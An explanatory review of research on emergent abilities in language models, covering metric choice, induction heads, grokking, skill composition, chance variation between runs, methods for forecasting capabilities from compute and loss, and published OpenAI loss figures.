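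Du and colleagues found that scores rose gradually once the loss was below 2.2, which is a threshold rather than a leap. They applied continuous scores only to the exams, but marked the mathematics problems by exact match on the final answer. With exact-match marking, many small improvements could still produce a late rise. The value of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokens.

Du and colleagues think the exams showed a threshold because they were harder than the reading-comprehension tests. The models may also have had the knowledge but not yet learned to answer with the letter of an option. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reading-comprehension tests used a similar format and showed no threshold. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that the mix of questions matters too. It sorted the questions in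 six tasks that showed a threshold by difficulty and used a continuous score. Among smaller models, opposite trends on easy and hard questions roughly cancelled out, which kept the average flat. The average rose sharply once larger models were improving on both.

The cleanest test so far uses one-token answers. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave models a prompt with a single correct next token, such as the next number in a repeated sequence, and measured the probability of that token. With only one token, there are no probabilities to multiply together, and the measure has no cut-off. They tested Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training, at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. The probability stayed very small for much of training,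 then jumped between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

The models are tiny and the tasks elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues say it is unknown whether the result holds for larger models and more advanced abilities. The jumps also occurred during training, whereas the 2022 claims were based on comparing finished models of different sizes. But the result rules out the scoring explanation for these cases.

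The ten runs at each size acquired the same skill at different times, and some of the smaller models never acquired it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues had already studied this kind of chance variation with more runs in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025). In one experiment, they trained 200 small models at each size on addition with numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the 40-digit sums and one that mostly couldn't.

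Zhao and colleagues then replaced exact match with a measure that has no cut-off, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. They got a similar result on MMLU with 80 copies of a 500-million-parameter model, each with its last layers reset at random and then retrained. The copies' loss on ordinary training text formed a single group, so the split was specific to the task.

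As the models got larger, however, the share of successful runs rose gradually, apart from an abrupt change at the smallest size that could learn the task. This partly reconciles the two sides, because any one model may clearly have or lack the skill even though the chance of having it changes smoothly with size. Developers usually train one large model per size, so a published curve may show a jump or a steady climb depending on which runs happened to succeed.

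Very large comparisons could miss jumps because they average over many different models. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks across more than 5,700 models from a public leaderboard. The models differed in their data and training, so even if each family had jumped, the jumps would have come at different model sizes and blurred together in the average.

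Two reviews from 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments* and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, conclude that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported jumps, which fits the evidence. The critique shows that the shape of a curve depends on the score, so a jump in exact match alone does not show that the model changed abruptly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends repeating the test with a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones and varying the prompts before calling an ability emergent.

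### Smooth improvement and predictability

Even where a continuous score removes the jump, a useful ability may still arrive suddenly, or at a point no one could have predicted. Wei pointed out that he and his colleagues had already seen loss improve in models whose test scores were still at chance, but that this had not let them predict the larger models' scores.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict pass-or-fail score but let small models try each question up to 100,000 times. Models that would normally score zero succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and this rate rose steadily with size, which supports the claim that ordinary tests are too coarse. On several tasks, though, the rate accelerated faster than the standard formula allows, and Hu and colleagues concluded that multi-step reasoning could not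 explain this. Although the improvement was smooth, extending the usual curve from the smallest models would have underestimated the larger models' performance.

Jumps are also only one way scores can be hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18. Among the rest, some scores jumped, while others were noisy, showed no trend or got worse with scale.

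Barak adds that people often don't know how to break a hard task into simpler steps until someone has solved it. Without the steps, forecasters can't measure per-step accuracy on small models or choose a value of L for the formula. Even with the steps, a small error in the estimated per-step accuracy can change the forecast a lot. If a task takes 100 steps and a forecaster expects a per-step accuracy of 98%, the formula gives a 13% chance of success. If the true accuracy is 99%, the chance is 37%.

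## What inside a model could make an ability appear suddenly?

Some jumps remain even when performance is measured with continuous scores, so researchers have looked for causes inside the network. Most of their findings are about changes during a single training run, which may not have the same causes as the jumps between models of different sizes reported in 2022.

### Induction heads

The best-documented case is a circuit, meaning a group of a network's components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Language models process text in layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that continue a repeated sequence. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", counting each word as one token:

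1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it. The position of "sat" now holds a record that "cat" came before it.
2. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer searches for a position that follows an earlier "cat", and finds "sat". This is the induction head.
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next token is "sat".

The circuit also works on random tokens, because it doesn't depend on what the words mean. It is a simple form of in-context learning.

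Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap was under 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to leave a bump in the overall loss curve. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

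The researchers also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. One-layer models can't form the circuit because the second head needs the output of the first, and they never showed the jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that a single head could also search by the previous token, one-layer models did gain in-context learning, and deeper models gained it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, switching off the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a controlled task, where the loss fell suddenly to near zero as the circuit formed.

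The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 saved copies from each large training run, and they did not switch off heads in these models. A more basic change, such as the model learning to combine its layers, could have produced both the heads and the improvement.

Induction heads also don't explain why larger models can do things smaller ones can't. In models of many sizes, the jump came at about the same point in training and left about the same gap between how well the model predicts the 50th token and the 500th. A larger model still predicts both tokens better, so equal gaps don't mean equal ability. But something else must account for the few-shot tasks that only the largest GPT-3 model could do.

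### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorised its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network trained on half of all possible equations, and its accuracy on those was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to become almost perfect.

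Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what was happening inside a similar network, which was learning addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, using trigonometric identities. On a clock face with 113 positions, for example, turning the hand 100 places from 0 and then 20 more leaves it at 7, which is 100 + 20 modulo 113. The network does this at five frequencies at once, and only the correct answer fits all five well. Removing these frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved performance.

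Once they knew the method, the researchers could track it through training with two hidden measures. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, which shows how well the rotation method works alone. They also calculated the loss on the training examples without those frequencies, which shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Training went through three phases, counted in epochs, or passes through the training data:

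| Epochs | Inside the network | Loss on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorises the training pairs | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | The rotation circuit forms gradually and reliance on memory falls | Still high |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Falls suddenly |

The last phase depends on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters. The rotation circuit can solve the task with smaller parameters than memorisation needs, so weight decay favours it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account of two competing circuits also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the general solution goes back to memorising when researchers train it further on too little data.

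Nanda and colleagues could define the hidden measures only after working out the algorithm the model ended up with, and even then they could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends heavily on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar constraint, although Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. With enough training data, the delay between learning the training examples and learning new ones disappeared, but performance on both still improved sharply. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

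It's less clear how much of this applies to language models, which are trained on most of their pre-training text only once or a few times and so have less chance to memorise it first. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) nevertheless reports grokking in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The tokens' routes became more organised after the training loss had levelled off, at different times for different groups of data. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) argues that pre-training alone may not explain the result, because earlier work on such models tested them after extra fine-tuning. It instead traces delayed generalisation in grammar across model copies saved during pre-training.

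Grokking does not always happen. The model in *Too Big to Think* (2025) reached about 98% on the kinds of addition and subtraction it had practised, but stayed at 0% on held-out problems combining 5 and 7, however long it was trained. Grokking shows that a sudden improvement can follow gradual internal progress, but it is weak evidence that most emergent abilities arise this way.

### Tasks that need several skills

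A model can keep failing a task that combines several skills while it improves at each one. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of acquiring each missing skill at every training step, and a task needs ten skills. After t steps, the chance that the model has any particular skill is 1 − 0.99^t, and the chance that it has all ten is (1 − 0.99^t)^10. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy formula of this form.

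| Training steps | Chance of having one particular skill | Chance of having all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 24% |
| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 400 | 98% | 83% |

The calculation is like the one for exact-match answers, but it multiplies across skills instead of tokens. Giving partial credit for a nearly correct answer may not reveal which skills the model already has. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) argues that scores that ignore a task's structure can confuse the debate over whether emergence comes from the choice of metric.

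In practice, the skills may improve at very different times, and then the weakest one limits performance most. Suppose a model translates a word correctly 95% of the time but spells a word backwards correctly only 2% of the time. It will produce a correct reversed translation about 2% of the time. If its accuracy at reversing words improves to 90%, its accuracy on the combined task rises to about 86%, without any improvement in translation.

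Okawa and colleagues tested the idea on small image generators. The training pictures covered four of the eight combinations of two shapes, two colours and two sizes. The models first learned to draw new combinations that differed from a training picture in one feature, and later those that differed in two. Success on new combinations rose suddenly. But the researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct, so the scoring method itself introduced some of the multiplication.

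In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in nine open language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested copies saved during training on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. The composite tasks usually passed a fixed accuracy threshold after their components had. The order was also similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean an identical order). Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

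This is good evidence that skills build on one another in real language models. But the order was consistent only when the researchers used the same accuracy threshold for every model, not when they used a fraction of each model's best score. The study also didn't measure how suddenly the skills appeared.

Some theories extend the argument to model size. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) derives that scaling a model up tenfold doubles the number of skills it can combine at the same level of competence. A model that is reasonably good at single skills would be as good at pairs after a tenfold increase, and at groups of four after a hundredfold increase.

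*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) predicts a sharper change. It assumes that a model can combine skills A and C if its training data contain enough examples of A with B and of B with C. A model trained with little compute, and therefore little data, can combine few pairs of skills. Once compute passes a certain amount, a small further increase lets the model combine most pairs.

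*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) finds a related effect during training, in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically. A single linking fact can suddenly make many inferences possible. For example, suppose a model has learned the order of heights within each of two groups of ten people. If it then learns that the shortest person in one group is taller than the tallest in the other, it can infer the result of all 100 comparisons between the groups. These theories explain how a jump could happen, but the training they assume is much simpler than real training.

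### How many small jumps can produce a smooth loss curve

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills or facts, called quanta. The model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Learning a new quantum sharply improves the model's predictions of the tokens that depend on it, but barely changes its average loss.

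For example, suppose each token depends on a single skill, and a fraction 1/(k × (k + 1)) of tokens depends on skill number k. Half of all tokens then depend on skill 1, a sixth on skill 2 and about one in 10,000 on skill 100. Each token adds 1 to the loss if the model lacks that token's skill.

| Skills learned | Average extra loss | Has skill 10? | Has skill 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1667 | No | No |
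| 9 | 0.1000 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.0909 | Yes | No |
| 50 | 0.0196 | Yes | No |
| 99 | 0.0100 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 0.0099 | Yes | Yes |

A test of skill 100 would show a complete change between the last two rows, while the average loss fell by only 0.0001.

In general, if the frequencies follow a power law, the extra loss after a model has learned n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, where α depends on how quickly the frequencies fall. If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, so the extra loss follows a scaling law in model size. It also follows a scaling law in the amount of data if a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill. If each skill takes 1,000 examples, a model in the case above needs about 110,000 tokens to learn skill 10 and about 10 million to learn skill 100.

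Michaud and colleagues built a task with this structure. It had 500 subtasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. In each one, a small network had to classify the sum of three particular digits in a string of zeros and ones as odd or even. Total loss fell smoothly, while loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The researchers saw this with more training steps, more data and larger networks, so the same mechanism can produce jumps both within a training run and between model sizes.

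Real language models fit the theory less neatly. Michaud and colleagues measured loss on about 10 million individual tokens in Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped at a single size, but for most it improved at several. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. If so, the theory is hard to test, because it fits both sudden and gradual improvement. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be chance, since they had only one run per size.

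They also tried to find the quanta by grouping tokens that affected the smallest model's parameters in similar ways. Some groups made sense, including one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this result only weakly supports the theory.

The model also treats skills as independent, which conflicts with Liu and colleagues' finding that composite tasks tend to appear after their components. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) develops an alternative called the Domino model, in which a network learns skills one after another. The paper argues that the original model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with more training steps, and that the Domino model seems to match published scaling laws better on this point.

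*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quantization model to explain why larger models gain less when data are limited. Repeating text adds no examples of skills missing from it, so a larger model has less to learn with its additional capacity.

### Chance differences between training runs

If a larger model is more likely to learn a skill, as Zhao and colleagues argue, the size at which a jump appears depends partly on chance.

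Suppose a training run has a 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% chance of success at four increasing model sizes. The average over many runs rises gradually. But a developer who trains one model per size sees only success or failure at each size, and has a 71% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success. The jump could come at the second, third or fourth size, so another developer repeating the experiment might report a different threshold.

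In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, the most common result jumped sharply at a certain model size, while the average changed more gradually. In a related counting task, some random seeds gave an almost straight line across model sizes and others gave a sudden jump.

A grammar experiment suggests that runs split into two groups because larger models are more likely to follow one rule consistently, but not always the correct one. The researchers trained small models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and a shortcut based on word order. They then tested which rule each model had learned. Most three-layer models scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the shortcut.

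The split on MMLU largely reflected whether the copies answered in the right format. When only 5% of the retraining data came from MMLU, most of the 500-million-parameter copies scored near zero because they did not answer with a valid option. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about chance level or better. Copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached at least about chance level with only 10%. Part of a jump on a multiple-choice test may come from learning how to answer rather than learning the subject.

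These MMLU results only partly test how chance affects pre-training, because the researchers reset only the last layers of an existing model. Training many large models from scratch would have cost too much.

### From a single run to different model sizes

Small models can also change abruptly during training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time, using five random seeds. They place a transition at steps 230 to 250. Around then, the average length of the correct words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of non-words peaked and then fell sharply. The loss curve showed no comparably abrupt change.

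Hong and Hong argue that scoring can't explain the transition because they used continuous statistics. This argument is not fully convincing, because those statistics depend on first marking each word as correct or incorrect, and one wrong letter makes a word incorrect. Gradual improvement in predicting letters could therefore produce a sharp rise in correct longer words. The timing is also imprecise, since they describe step 300 as approaching the transition and step 350 as part of it. They studied only the model's output, at one size, so the result can't show what changed inside the model or what a larger one would gain.

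A model may need to reach a minimum size before it can have an ability. A standard model needs two layers to form induction heads, and in Zhao and colleagues' addition task, one-layer models failed on longer sums however wide the researchers made them. But every model on the 2022 list of emergent abilities is far larger than these minimums.

Pre-training loss provides a better link. As the previous section described, Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. If an ability appears at a certain loss, a small model can reach that loss late in training, a larger one can reach it sooner, and one that is too small may never reach it. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, uses this argument to interpret emergent abilities as transitions during training.

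If training runs gain a skill abruptly but at times that vary by chance, stopping them all at the same point leaves some models with the skill and others without it. If larger models tend to gain it earlier, a larger share of them will have it by then. The Pythia models in the one-token tests behaved partly like this, though even the largest of them was less than 0.1% of PaLM's size.

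## Can a larger model's abilities be predicted before it is trained?

If models with the same pre-training loss have similar abilities, a developer can try to forecast a large model's test scores by predicting its loss from its training compute and then converting that loss into accuracy. Meta used a version of this method for Llama 3.

### The two-step method

For the first step, the developer trains a series of small models and fits a scaling law to their losses:

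L = E + λ / C^α

C is the training compute, E is the irreducible loss, and λ and α determine how large the rest of the loss is and how quickly it shrinks. The second step often uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which a model gets half the questions right, and k determines how steep the curve is. Small models often score close to zero, which gives little information about where the curve rises. Forecasters may therefore have to fit the curve to larger existing models, including those from other developers.

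In an example with invented numbers, E is 1.7. The loss above E is 0.8 at 10^20 FLOP and shrinks by 30% each time compute increases tenfold. For the test, L₀ is 1.88 and k is 20.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2.500 | under 0.01% |
| 10^21 | 2.260 | 0.05% |
| 10^22 | 2.092 | 1.4% |
| 10^23 | 1.974 | 13% |
| 10^24 | 1.892 | 44% |

Suppose the developer has trained models only up to 10^22 FLOP and forecasts a score of 44% for a model a hundred times larger. If the true loss is 0.03 higher than forecast, an error of 1.6%, the model will score 30%. If it is 0.03 lower, the model will score 59%. At 10^22 FLOP, the same error in either direction would keep the score between about 1% and 3%.

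The difference comes from the slope of the sigmoid, which is k × accuracy × (1 − accuracy). At 50% accuracy, a change of 0.01 in loss changes accuracy by 5 percentage points. An error of 0.03 in L₀ throws off the predicted accuracy as much as an error of 0.03 in the loss.

Forecasts of loss can be more accurate than this. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) predicted the losses of two models to within 0.7%, using runs with about 300 times less compute. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one model in an open series called Delphi, reports a forecast that the Marin team registered for the largest model in the series, which has 25 billion parameters and used 10^23 FLOP. That forecast also used 300 times less compute and was within 0.2% of the final loss. In the invented example, an error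 of 0.2% in loss would shift the score by about two points.

These results depend on careful small experiments. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that scaling laws hold even for models with 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate). No trend was visible with 4 combinations of settings per model size, but the law was accurate with 256. Even then, fits to different samples of runs agreed near the data but diverged further from it, mainly because their estimates of the irreducible loss E varied widely. In the example above, E makes up 90% of the forecast loss at 10^24 FLOP.

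### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Researchers at Apple left out the loss step. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q directly to compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

A and α differ for each test. Scores on multiple-choice tests were first rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

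The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Suppose a model trained with 10^21 FLOP scores 10%, so −ln(Q) is 2.30, and every tenfold increase in compute multiplies −ln(Q) by 0.6. Models trained with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP then score 25%, 44% and 61%, and a model trained with 10^20 FLOP scores 2%.

Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs that used up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In a comparison of methods, the direct formula had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% for the two-step method with a sigmoid. They attribute the difference to the second step amplifying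 errors from the first.

This is good evidence for the direct method over short extrapolations, but 6.7 times is far less than the 300 times over which others have forecast loss. The formula was also fitted only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so it can't forecast an ability that none of the small models has.

The result also depends on the training data, not just on compute. When the researchers trained similar models only on C4, a collection of general web text, the models stayed at chance on code and mathematics. A forecast therefore applies only to the mix of training data it was made for.

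### Why single tasks are harder to predict than averages

Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict partly because it depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the three wrong options 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 0.04 but one of the wrong options 0.05, so it answers incorrectly despite doubling the probability of the correct option.

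Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five model families by calculating how closely the score on each question followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. The proportion of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40% when the score was the correct option's share of the probability given to all the listed options, and it was lower still for accuracy.

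The Brier score did not help, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting those probabilities too, which may be possible because they tend to change along with the probability of the right option.

Performance on other tasks is irregular for reasons nobody has fully explained. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found smooth improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) and showed that small changes to an experiment can alter the trend. On a test of common-sense questions, one group's models got better and then worse as their loss fell, while another group's improved steadily. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which of two training datasets looked better.

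The 39% figure should not be taken as a general rate, because some of the 46 tasks may have been too hard for models of the size tested. The tasks and their results came from Gadre and colleagues, whose largest model had 6.9 billion parameters.

Gadre and colleagues themselves found that averages were much easier to predict. They trained 104 models on three datasets and used a two-step method, with an exponential curve instead of a sigmoid. These are their relative errors in predicting the error rate of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which used about 20 times more compute than all the runs behind the forecast:

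| What they predicted | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 26% | 82% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 1.9% | 17% |
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.05% | 2.9% |
| Average of 46 tasks | 0.8% | 2.8% |

The forecasts for MMLU alone were also within 3%, but this is probably because models of that size still score close to chance on it.

Averaging helps because a forecast that is too high on one task can cancel out one that is too low on another. But the error rose from 0.05% to 10.6% when the researchers left the largest model out of the fit. An average is also a poor guide to any particular ability. If a model's score on one of 46 tasks rose from 0 to 100%, the average would rise by only about two points. Averages are therefore much more useful for comparing training methods than for warning of one dangerous skill.

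More flexible curves can make predictions for single tasks more accurate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the training histories of many open models. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curve. However, it relies partly on a model's earlier accuracy scores, so it is best suited to tasks on which progress is already visible.

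### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

Prediction is hardest when every existing model scores at chance on a task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that weaker models began to score above chance after fine-tuning on examples of the task, and that with more examples, even weaker models did so. The researchers could therefore measure how the number of examples changed the level of ability at which models begin to score above chance, then use that trend to estimate the level needed without fine-tuning.

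They represented the score as flat until the pre-training loss falls to a threshold T, and as a rising straight line below it. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

T = a × (ln D)^b + c

In the simplest case, where b is 1, dividing D by eight lowers T by the same amount each time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ability appears at a loss of 2.10 after fine-tuning on 4,096 examples, at 2.02 with 512 and at 1.94 with 64. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.86 for 8 examples. Snell and colleagues treat this as the threshold for a model that has had no fine-tuning but sees 8 examples in its prompt.

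They fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. They counted a forecast as successful if the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, and the forecasts met this criterion on all four tasks. The criterion is loose, since a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 0.1 in the invented example above. However, many of the forecasts were much closer.

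They then removed the most advanced copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. The earliest successful forecast for MMLU came at 4.3 times less compute than the ability needed. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, 2.3 times for a test of grammatical judgement and 1.9 times for common-sense questions.

The Llama 2 models almost never solved the hard programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, and the largest scored 0.16%. Snell and colleagues also forecast when this ability would appear, estimating about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the forecast, because Meta's largest open Llama 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

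In 2023, OpenAI had reported a forecast across a much larger gap in compute. It predicted GPT-4's performance on programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. Those small models could already solve some of the problems, so OpenAI could extend an existing trend, whereas Snell and colleagues were trying to predict the point at which performance would start to improve.

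### The best result from 2026

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, got much further by making the test easier. They gave small models part of a worked solution, for example its first half, or the whole solution with half the words hidden. Accuracy rose smoothly with the size of the hint, even for models that scored almost nothing without one.

More hints and more compute had similar effects, so the researchers fitted both with a single S-shaped curve. Accuracy depends on

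β₁ × log₁₀(C) + β₂ × H + β₃

where H is the size of the hint and the β values are fitted, along with a minimum and a maximum accuracy. Suppose that ten times more compute helps as much as an extra 20% of the solution. A small model that sees 60% of the solution then performs like a model with 1,000 times more compute and no hint. To forecast the larger model, the researchers put its compute into the formula and set H to zero.

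Their best forecast was for the largest Delphi model, which solved 25.9% of GSM8K problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of this score and used only models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

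They also tested released models after post-training, on the AIME mathematics competition and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. An ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter version would score almost 100% on AIME. That model scored 12%, and the forecast made with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and tests, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

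This is a large improvement, but several things make it weaker as a way to forecast new abilities:

- **The best version needs a teacher.** For the GSM8K forecast, the researchers did not put the hint in the small model's prompt. They combined the model's choice of each token with that of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, which could see the full solution. When they tried to use a model from the same family as the teacher for the post-trained models, the forecasts were poor.
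- **It needs repeated training runs.** With three runs at most sizes, the average error on GSM8K was 3.3 points. With only one, it was 10.2. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models of the same size can differ by chance.
- **The researchers already knew the answers.** The large models existed before the forecasts, and the main results exclude cases in which every model scored zero. They therefore don't show how often the method would predict an ability that fails to appear.
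- **Someone must already have solved the problems.** The method needs a correct worked solution to each one, which may not exist for the hardest tasks. The researchers have not yet tried it on long tasks in which a model acts as an agent.

The largest Delphi model also used only about a third of GPT-3's training compute, so the method remains untested near the frontier.

### How post-training changes the forecast

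Most of these methods predict the scores of base models, but users mostly get post-trained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute and the best current post-training. It uses results from about 7,000 model versions released between 2022 and 2026. For each of six benchmarks, it fits a curve near the top of the range of older models' scores and checks whether the curve holds for newer models.

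On four of the six, the share of newer models under the curve was within 2 percentage points of what the researchers expected. In mathematical reasoning, newer models kept rising above the curve. The performance achievable with the same pre-training compute improved each year, so a forecast from compute alone would have been too low. Improvements in post-training are a likely reason, though better pre-training data could have the same effect.

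Pre-training loss is the easiest to predict, often to within 1% over a 300-fold increase in compute, as long as the data and training method stay the same. Average scores across many tasks are the next most predictable. Researchers can also predict some individual task scores to within a few points once smaller models have begun to improve on those tasks. Giving small models hints may make such predictions possible for tasks they still fail.

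No method has reliably predicted how much compute a frontier model will need to gain a particular new ability. Predicting when the ability will appear is even harder, because that also depends on when a developer will use that much compute and how much its data and post-training will have improved by then. Developers can plan a training run around its expected loss, but they have to test the model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability.

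## What do OpenAI's and Anthropic's own loss figures show?

Forecasts of a model's abilities usually start with its pre-training loss, which the leading AI companies long kept secret. OpenAI published a series of its loss figures on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. Loss has fallen a long way at both companies since 2023. But some of the biggest gains in capability came while loss was flat, and when OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly, capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster.

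### OpenAI's curve

Pachocki gives the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. It was 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, and 0.732 for an unreleased model from the same month.

These differences look small because loss is a logarithm. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.47, and GPT-6.2 Astra's to about 2.14. The typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 40% to 47%. Over many tokens, the difference multiplies. If both models split a 100-token piece of code into the same tokens and do exactly as well on it as their averages, GPT-6.2 Astra gives that text about 1.6 million times the probability that GPT-4o does.

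Nearly all of this improvement came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was the one clear exception. Loss then began to fall with GPT-5.3.

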